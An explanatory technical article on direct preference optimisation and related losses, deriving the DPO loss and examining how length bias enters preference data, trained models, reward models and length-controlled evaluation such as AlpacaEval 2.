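# Odds ratios and length normalisation in preference optimisation of language models

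## Preference pairs and the reward a language model assigns to a response

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better, and training raises the score of the better response relative to that of the worse one. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues. DPO computes the score from the probabilities that the language model being trained gives to the two responses, so no separate model has to grade them. Many later methods change only how they compute the score from the probabilities.

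That change can matter because responses differ in length. Length affects a score summed over a response's tokens differently from one averaged over them, and models trained on preferences are known to write longer answers than their quality warrants.

DPO and its relatives are now one of several stages in training a model. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 among the 2025 models that used some form of DPO. He thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, because most large labs have the engineers to get more out of reinforcement learning. He also thinks the base model and the data matter far more than the exact loss.

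### The probability of a response

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt x and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π_θ(y | x) = ∏ₜ π_θ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Here π_θ is the policy, the model in training, and θ stands for its parameters. The number of tokens in y is |y|.

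Such products shrink very fast. Two hundred tokens with a probability of 0.4 each multiply to about 10^−80, and nine hundred of them to a number too small for ordinary double-precision arithmetic, which stops near 10^−308. Programs therefore work with (natural) logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log π_θ(y | x) = Σₜ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

No probability exceeds 1, so no term in this sum is positive. A token with probability 0.4 contributes −0.92, and even a token with probability close to 1 lowers the sum slightly. The log-probability of a response therefore falls with every token, so a long response usually has a lower log-probability than a short one, regardless of quality.

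Machine translation researchers encountered the bias towards short text well before anyone trained chatbots on preferences. Their systems searched for the most probable translation, which favoured short sentences. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, explains that a wider search increases this bias because it is better at finding the short sentences. A common remedy was to divide the log-probability by the sentence's length. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), some length normalisation, together with a penalty for leaving parts of the source untranslated, raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 30.3 to 31.4. The bias need not carry over to preference training. Translation systems used the log-probability to pick among finished candidates, but in preference training it is part of a loss, which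 training can lower by changing the probabilities themselves.

### Supervised fine-tuning and what it leaves out

Before preference training, developers usually train a model on prompts paired with good answers. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises −log π_θ(y | x), which makes those answers more probable. Every token of the answer has equal weight. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) expresses this by giving each token's gradient a coefficient of 1.

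In different papers, "log π(y | x)" can mean either the sum or the average of the token log-probabilities, so anyone who compares formulas across papers, or checks code against a paper, first has to find out which is meant. Wang and colleagues divide the SFT objective by the number of tokens. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, write the probability of a sequence as if it were the plain product but define it as the length-normalised version, and flag the exceptions.

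SFT teaches only by imitation, with nothing in the loss to mark one answer as worse than another. Good demonstrations are also often harder to collect than judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov and colleagues tried fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, but when summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model was not significantly better than the SFT model they had started from.

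### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winning, l for losing). One of the datasets that Rafailov and colleagues used was Anthropic's collection of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses by a language model and a label showing which one a human preferred. For most recent pairs, a strong model provides the label instead. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used a typical method in *SimPO*. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from the model they were about to train, scored them with a small ranking model, and kept the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

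A label of this kind gives an order and no magnitude. The usual way to get from orders to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their games. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of one response beating another depends on the two rewards, r_1 and r_2 for short, as follows:

p(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

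The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1; its argument z is the logit. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, because it depends only on their difference, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

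To fit rewards to a set of labelled pairs, one maximises the probability that the model gives to the labels. For a single pair this amounts to minimising the logistic loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal. It drops to 0.20 when the chosen response leads by 1.5 and rises to 1.70 when it trails by 1.5. The loss never reaches zero, so a pair already in the right order still contributes a gradient, which shrinks as the lead grows.

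Bradley-Terry is a strong assumption about people's preferences. A single number per response cannot represent the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The plain logistic loss also does not account for how difficult a labeller found the choice.

### Reward maximisation with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that DPO set out to simplify, uses the logistic loss to train a separate reward model. It then trains the policy to produce responses which that reward model scores highly. Left to itself, this second step goes wrong, because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, and a policy that wanders far enough will find text that scores well and reads badly. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away:

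maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. This divergence is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and infinite if the policy gives positive probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model. The factor β controls how strongly the training objective penalises the divergence.

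PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, takes a lot of memory and computation. Wang and colleagues point out that it keeps four models in memory (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward) and has to generate new responses throughout training.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it analytically. The derivation is short, and Lambert writes out every step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

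For a fixed prompt, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from the policy π. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and writing r/β as log exp(r/β) gathers everything into one logarithm:

minimise E[ log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

The denominator is the reference model with each response reweighted according to its reward. If it were a probability distribution, the whole expression would be a KL divergence, and the minimum would be obvious. It is not one, since its values do not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing by their total repairs this. That total, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), is the partition function, and the repaired distribution is

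π_r(y | x) = (1/Z(x)) · π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The objective is now KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are equal, so π_r is the optimal policy for the reward r. If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e times as large under π_r as under the reference model.

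As a recipe for training this is useless, because Z(x) runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^1000 strings of 200 tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around instead and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The intractable term is still there, but it depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and Bradley-Terry uses only their difference. The term cancels:

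r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π_r(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_r(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

It remains to put the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π_r and insert the difference into the logistic loss. The result, averaged over all pairs in the dataset, is the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

The quantity that has taken over the role of the reward is

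r̂_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

and its usual name is the implicit reward. It is positive when training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative when training has made it less so. In code it is β times a sum over tokens, each token contributing its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. These contributions can have either sign, so the implicit reward, unlike the log-probability itself, does not have to fall as a response gets longer.

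Dropping β log Z(x) loses nothing, at least in theory. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards which differ only by a function of the prompt yield the same preference probabilities and the same best policy. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every family of such equivalent rewards includes one of the form β log(π/π_ref).

The derivation covers all possible responses, but the loss is computed only on a fixed set of pairs, which leaves the policy's behaviour on other responses largely unconstrained. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO models wrote answers whose lengths fell well outside the range in their training pairs.

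In early tests on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Later comparisons have tended to put reinforcement learning slightly ahead.

### The gradient

The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does to a single pair:

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(r̂_θ(x, y_l) − r̂_θ(x, y_w)) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

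The bracket is a difference of two log-probability gradients. A step against ∇L_DPO pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor in front is a weight, and apart from β it lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round by a wide margin and approaches 0 when the ranking is right by a wide margin, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate. (In their appendix they print the two rewards inside σ in the opposite order. The version in their main text, given here, is the right one, and Lambert's derivation agrees with it.)

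The loss gives every token in a response the same weight, so it does not identify which words made an answer better. Each token adds its own term to the gradient, so a 200-token response contributes twice as many terms as a 100-token response.

The loss also does not fix the level of either probability. Log-ratios of +10 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one produce the same loss as −5 and −20, but in the second case the chosen response has become less probable than it was before training. This happens in real runs, and researchers call it likelihood displacement.

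### A worked pair

Suppose the chosen response to a prompt has 200 tokens and the rejected response has 100. Partway through training, the chosen response has a mean log-probability per token of −0.9 under the policy and −0.95 under the reference model. For the rejected response, the means are −1.1 and −1.05, respectively. The example uses β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO.

| | Chosen (y_w) | Rejected (y_l) |
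|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 100 |
| Mean log-probability, policy | −0.90 | −1.10 |
| Mean log-probability, reference | −0.95 | −1.05 |
| Summed log-probability, policy | −180 | −110 |
| Summed log-probability, reference | −190 | −105 |
| Log-ratio (policy minus reference) | +10 | −5 |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | +1.0 | −0.5 |

The margin between the log-ratios is 10 − (−5) = 15. Multiplying this by β gives a logit of 1.5, so the loss is −log σ(1.5), or about 0.20. At the first step of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The weight in the gradient, σ(−1.5), is about 0.18, down from 0.5 at the first step.

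The chosen response has a higher mean log-probability per token under the policy than the rejected one, −0.9 against −1.1, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.41 and 0.33. Its summed log-probability is nevertheless 70 lower, because it is twice as long. DPO still scores the chosen response higher because the gap is larger under the reference model, at 85. The margin of 15 is the difference between these two gaps, which is also how the standard code computes it.

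The reference model only partly removes the effect of length from the score. Because the score is a sum over tokens, the same change per token changes the score more for a long response than for a short one. Here the policy has moved by 0.05 per token on both responses, up on the chosen one and down on the rejected one, yet the chosen response contributes 10 of the 15 points of margin and the rejected response only 5. If both had been 100 tokens long, the same changes per token would have given a margin of 10 and a loss of 0.31.

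The pair also shows the effect of β. At β = 0.5, the logit would be 7.5 and the loss less than 0.001, so training on this pair would barely move the policy any further from the reference model. At β = 0.05, the loss would be 0.39, and moving further could still reduce it substantially.

### Three choices behind every loss

DPO adds up the contributions of all tokens, compares them with a reference model, and uses probabilities. Other losses differ from it on one or more of these points.

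The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which documents the training of Liquid AI's models, describes a family of losses that keep DPO's implicit reward but divide it by the number of tokens in the response, so the sum over tokens becomes an average. The derivation above does not carry over unchanged, because dividing each reward by its own response's length also divides the β log Z(x) term inside it, and the terms from the two responses then cancel only if the lengths are equal.

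Other methods do without the reference model. Keeping one takes up memory, but it never changes, so one can compute its log-probabilities before training starts, which according to Lambert halves peak memory use. Without a reference model, a summed score would compare −180 with −110 in the worked pair, and training would have to overcome a gap of 70 that is mostly due to length. Meng and colleagues warn that this forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences. Their method, SimPO, drops the reference model and averages the log-probabilities over the response's tokens.

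Finally, a loss can compare odds, p / (1 − p), instead of probabilities, as ORPO does. Length matters here too, because the chosen response as a whole has a probability of about 10^−78 under the policy. With p that small, 1 − p is practically 1 and the odds are practically equal to the probability. ORPO therefore takes p to be the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.41 for this response.

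## How to detect length bias in preference data and trained models

Preference training can lengthen a model's answers through its labels or its loss. The labellers may have favoured longer answers, and a loss that sums over tokens produces a larger margin when the responses are longer. Evaluation can also be biased, because a judge that favours length will rate a long-winded model too highly. This distorts the evaluation without changing the model, unless the same judge also labelled the training pairs. The fix depends on whether the bias comes from the data, the loss or the judge, so it helps to identify the source first.

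Length bias is a preference for longer answers that their quality doesn't explain. Some answers are longer because they contain something the reader needed, so token counts alone cannot prove bias.

### Checking the labels

The quickest check is to compare the mean lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. Park and colleagues did this for two human-labelled datasets in the first study of length exploitation in DPO. In Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH), the chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. These differences of 5% and 8% are small compared with the standard deviations of the lengths, which are about 74 tokens for HH and 14 for TL;DR.

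One way to measure length bias in preference data is to always pick the longer answer and count how often this matches the label. This shows how often the longer answer wins, which a difference in mean length does not. If length and label are unrelated, the two should match about half the time. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52% agreement would be weak evidence of an association, but 56% would be strong evidence. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) reports agreement of 55.7% on WebGPT (long answers to questions, with human labels), 59.6% on Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% on RLCD, a set of dialogues in which a model was instructed to write both the better and the worse answers.

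Length bias can be much stronger in pairs built from two models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines datasets whose chosen answers come from one model and whose rejected answers come from a smaller model of the same family. When Gemma 2 27B supplied the chosen answers and Gemma 2 9B the rejected ones, the chosen answer was longer in 87% of pairs, with a median difference of 723 characters. The share was 82% for Qwen3 4B against Qwen3 0.6B, but only 55% for a dataset built with Olmo 2 models. One such dataset with little length bias still produced a poor model, so low length bias does not guarantee a good dataset.

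Human raters seem to reward length, often without saying so. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI answers. Length had more weight in the ratings than any other feature, although the survey never mentioned it. People who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than the others, and that preference was associated with lower scores on safety-critical criteria.

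Preference labels can also favour short answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness labels, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because a short refusal is often the harmless answer. A dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness pairs can therefore look balanced overall while each part has its own length bias, so it helps to run the checks on each part separately.

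None of these checks can show whether the raters were wrong to prefer the longer answers. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that the labels cannot show this either, because adding a constant to the reward of every long response and subtracting it from every annotator's bias towards long responses leaves the probability of each label unchanged. Separating reward from bias requires outside knowledge of quality, such as whether an answer is correct.

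### What reward models made of a small imbalance

Singhal and colleagues studied length at each stage of RLHF (labels, reward model and policy) using Llama 7B models. They also ran DPO on the same data. The table compares their measurements.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
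| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Mean output length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean output length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Mean output length after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |

The correlation in the third row comes from sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so it does not reflect differences between prompts. The fourth row comes from sorting the outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so nearly all of the gain came from moving to longer bins. This within-bin share of 2% is somewhat unreliable because the lengths before and after PPO barely overlapped. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

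WebGPT had the smallest imbalance in its labels but the strongest dependence on length in its reward model, so ranking the three datasets by label imbalance alone would have put them in the wrong order. The WebGPT reward model probably depended so strongly on length because it learned little else from its data (second row). Singhal and colleagues found that most individual training pairs had a predicted margin near zero. Where the margin was large, the model's predictions mostly followed length, even when that made them wrong.

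Balancing the data by length helped only partly. The researchers discarded pairs until, for any given length difference, such as 20 tokens, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one as often as it was shorter. The correlation with length then disappeared on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. The reward model's accuracy on WebGPT also fell to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

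They then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. PPO with this formula beat the SFT model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, against 58%, 58% and 63% for PPO with the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favour length, but this cannot fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD and won only 48% and 52% of the time. Training for length under a KL penalty evidently changed other properties of the answers as well.

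### How the score depends on length

Length can also bias DPO through its implicit reward, which is a sum over tokens. Suppose both responses in the worked pair were twice as long, with the same mean log-ratios per token (+0.05 and −0.05).

| | Original pair | Both lengths doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, chosen and rejected | 200 and 100 | 400 and 200 |
| Log-ratio, chosen | +10 | +20 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | −5 | −10 |
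| Margin between log-ratios | 15 | 30 |
| Logit at β = 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Weight in the gradient | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The margin doubles even though the policy has moved no further on any token. This has two opposing effects during training. At the first step, when all pairs have equal weight, the longer pair contributes twice as many terms to the gradient. As training continues, the longer pair's weight drops sooner, so the shorter pair has more influence relative to its length.

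Doubling the lengths does not by itself favour long answers. If the policy had ranked this pair the wrong way round, with a margin of −15, doubling would have changed the margin to −30 and raised the loss from 1.70 to 3.05. A summed score magnifies whatever the policy has learned per token, and magnifies it more for the longer response of a pair. Methods such as SamPO and LD-DPO aim to remove this imbalance.

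The effect of length on a score depends on what the loss sums. Adding tokens can only lower a summed log-probability, but it can raise or lower a summed log-ratio. If both responses in the original pair were 100 tokens longer, with the same per-token means, the summed log-probability would fall from −180 to −270 for the chosen response and from −110 to −220 for the rejected one. The summed log-ratio would rise from +10 to +15 for the chosen response and fall from −5 to −10 for the rejected one. To interpret a claim such as "the loss favours long responses", the reader therefore needs to know whether the score includes a reference model.

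### From a small bias to answers twice as long

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on HH and TL;DR, and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. On average, these were about twice as long as both the chosen and the rejected answers in the data. Of the β values they tried (0.5, 0.1 and 0.05), smaller ones produced longer answers. On HH, within the first tenth of an epoch, the answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and the win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, had already peaked. After that, only the length and the KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suspect that the policy quickly exploited the judge's bias toward length and failed to learn subtler features of the preferences.

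A difference of a few tokens in the data can have such an effect partly because the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(r/β). If the reward r includes a small amount c for every token, this factor includes exp(c|y|/β), which grows exponentially with the response length |y|.

A simplified example shows how much a small preference for length can lengthen answers. Suppose that the reference model's answers have a 1 in 80 chance of ending at each token, and so average 80 tokens, and that raters prefer an answer that is 100 tokens longer by 51 to 49. Under Bradley-Terry, this means a reward difference of 0.04, or c = 0.0004 per token. The optimal policy's answers then average 85 tokens at β = 0.5, 117 at β = 0.1 and 219 at β = 0.05. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and real raters do not value every extra token equally, but answers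 in the experiments also get longer as β falls.

The formula does not always predict which features DPO will amplify. Ferrara and colleagues ran DPO on MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators. When one answer in a pair was at least one and a half times as long as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. Answers with markdown formatting beat answers without it at almost the same rate. According to the formula, both features should have become much more common. DPO added 96 tokens to the answers of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but the model's use of markdown, measured at equal length, rose by less than the variation between training runs. A planted feature, a signature with a certain kind of name, spread from half of the answers to more than 95%. An imbalance in the labels is therefore not enough to predict which features DPO will amplify, though it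 amplified length in all the experiments described here.

Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward hardly varied with length on the answers in the dataset, but that length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on the trained model's own answers. They conclude that the policy exploits its reward at lengths outside the range of the training data, as happens with separate reward models in RLHF.

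### Checking a trained model

On a policy's own answers, implicit reward tends to correlate positively with length whatever the policy has learned. When the policy samples a token, the expected log-ratio is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's distributions at that position, which is never negative. Implicit reward is proportional to the sum of these log-ratios, so on average it rises with each token. This would happen even if preference training had changed only the model's spelling. On answers sampled from the reference model, the expected log-ratio is never positive, so the reward tends to fall with length. Some of the correlation that Park and colleagues found on the model's own answers would therefore appear in any DPO model, which makes it weaker evidence of length bias than it seems.

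Labelled held-out pairs avoid this problem. Ferrara and colleagues measure how often the implicit reward agrees with the annotators, first on pairs whose answers differ greatly in length and then on the remaining pairs. A policy that has learned to score length will agree more often on the first group. After DPO, the gap in agreement was 13 percentage points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 9 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding a loss term to absorb the annotators' shared bias reduced the gap to between 0 and 5 points and removed about half of the extra length. The gap does not prove length bias either, since pairs with a large difference in length may also be easier to judge on their merits.

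The most direct check is to have the model answer the same prompts before and after training and compare the lengths. In the MultiPref experiment, the mean length rose from 289 to 385 tokens for the smaller model and from 310 to 378 for the larger one. The decoding settings should be the same before and after training, and the token limit should be generous. Singhal and colleagues point out that their Stack Exchange model's answers were already close to the limit before training, which left them little room to grow. The mean can barely move when answers are cut off at the limit, so it is useful to record how many reach it. Most of the lengthening on HH happened in the first tenth of an epoch, so measuring only at the end of training doesn't show when it began.

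Checking whether a length correction worked requires looking at text the trained model generates. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can tell whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far, because the policy's own responses differ from the fixed set. In one of their experiments, a length penalty during reinforcement learning shortened a Llama model's answers as intended, but the answers also became overconfident, and fewer of them were correct on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. After correcting for length, it is therefore worth checking other features too, at least confidence and accuracy.

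### Reward models that penalise length

Reward models also matter for DPO because developers often use them to label preference pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) still lists length among the features these models overvalue, and suggests that they learn this bias because longer answers in their training data tend to be more comprehensive. Results from newer tests are more mixed.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be lengthened without becoming any more or less correct. For each problem, the researchers took a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), and had a language model pad the correct answer to about 477 words. They counted how often five reward models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

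| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of the same length, and did well only when the right answer was also the long one. The four newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. In this test, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a short wrong answer above a long right one 44% of the time. A developer who used it to label pairs could end up training a policy to favour brevity over correctness.

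The direction of the bias also depends on the test. Skywork-Llama-8B gave the padded mathematics answers lower scores, but its scores rose with length across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models (the rank correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa). This may be because the correlation pools different prompts, and answers to prompts that call for length may also score higher. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Singhal and colleagues measured much higher within-prompt correlations in 2023, from 0.55 to 0.72, though with different models and prompts.

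### Excess length in released chatbots

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) presents YapBench, a benchmark that measures excess length in chatbots' answers to 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Some are factual questions ("Who wrote 1984?"), some ask for a single line of code, and some are so unclear that the model should ask what the user wants. Each prompt comes with a minimal sufficient answer. The score is the number of characters by which the model's answer exceeds this minimal answer, or zero if the model's answer is no longer than it. A model's overall result is the average of its median scores in the three categories.

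Among 76 models available at the end of 2025, excess length over the minimum ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. It could also vary by category within the same model. GPT-5 exceeded the minimum by a median of 8.5 characters on factual questions and 272.5 on unclear prompts. When sent only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, molybdenum and the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

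Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so the date accounts for about 4% of the variation. YapBench also cannot show what causes the extra text, because it tests finished products whose developers chose different data, training methods and house styles, and it has no measurements from before preference training. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least wordy model tested, had been trained with RLHF.

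## How to compare models when their answers differ in length

Developers usually evaluate a preference-trained model by comparing its answers with those of a fixed baseline model. A judge, in most cases another language model, picks the better answer to each prompt, and the model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. If the judge favours length, a model can raise its win rate just by writing longer answers, so a higher win rate does not by itself show that the answers are better.

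*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself on 805 prompts. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise. A reader who saw only the 64.3% could have mistaken a change in the instruction for an improvement in the model.

### The length-controlled win rate

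Papers on preference losses often report the length-controlled win rate of AlpacaEval 2, which Dubois and colleagues designed for this problem. The benchmark's 805 prompts represent what users typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. For each prompt, the judge receives the two answers in random order and returns a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate.

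The controlled win rate estimates what the average would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. It comes from a logistic regression, which passes a sum of terms through the logistic function σ to predict the judge's preference. For model m, baseline b and prompt x, with answers z_m and z_b, the prediction is

P(m beats b) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh((len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

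The term θ_m − θ_b is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length difference across prompts, and φ measures how strongly the judge's preference follows length. The function tanh flattens out towards −1 and 1, so each further increase in length has less effect. In the last term, γ_x measures how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much this difficulty affects the comparison.

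The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a joint regression to all models on the leaderboard (more than 120) to estimate γ_x for each prompt.
2. Keep these values and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so that a new entry leaves the older scores unchanged.
3. Set the length term to zero, predict the preference for every prompt, and average the predictions:

controlled win rate = 100 · mean over x of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

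A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and exchanging model and baseline still turns a score of 60% into 40%.

For example, suppose a model has θ_m − θ_b = −0.3 and φ = 0.6, and s is 100 tokens. On prompt A, as in the worked pair, the model's answer is 200 tokens long and the baseline's is 100. On prompt B, the model's answer is 300 tokens long and the baseline's is again 100.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
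|---|---|---|
| Length difference divided by s | 1 | 2 |
| Model term | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Length term, 0.6 · tanh | +0.46 | +0.58 |
| Prompt term | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Predicted win probability | 61% | 49% |
| The same without the length term | 50% | 35% |

The average falls from 55% to 43%. The model seemed slightly better than the baseline, but by the regression's estimate it would lose more often than it won if their answers were the same length.

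### How well the adjustment works

Dubois and colleagues gave several models the same instructions to be concise or detailed. These are some of the resulting win rates, in percent.

| Model and win rate | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), controlled | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
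| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

The adjustment removed nearly all of the effect for Mixtral and much of it for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points from the request for detail. The remaining differences may be due to content that only the longer answers included, or to an incomplete correction.

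The adjustment changed the order of well-known models on the leaderboard. A Mistral model trained with DPO, which also picked the best of 16 attempts at each answer, had a higher raw win rate than Claude 3 Opus (34.9% against 29.0%), but its answers were nearly twice as long. After the adjustment, its win rate was lower than Opus's (30.0% against 40.4%). Open models trained on preferences lost the most places.

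Dubois and colleagues checked the ranking against human judgement using Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 for the raw win rate to 0.98 for the controlled one. The evidence for this increase is suggestive but not strong (bootstrap p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's voters may also reward length, in which case the higher correlation would show only that GPT-4 Turbo rewards length more than they do. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.92 for the controlled win rate among 20 leading models, whose order is harder to predict because they are closer in quality.

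### When controlling for length removes quality

The adjustment can remove real improvements when they also make answers longer. Suppose preference training teaches a model to check its code for errors and to mention exceptions to its advice. Its answers become longer and better, and it wins most often where it has added the most text. The regression attributes much of this gain to length, so the controlled win rate excludes that part and underestimates the model.

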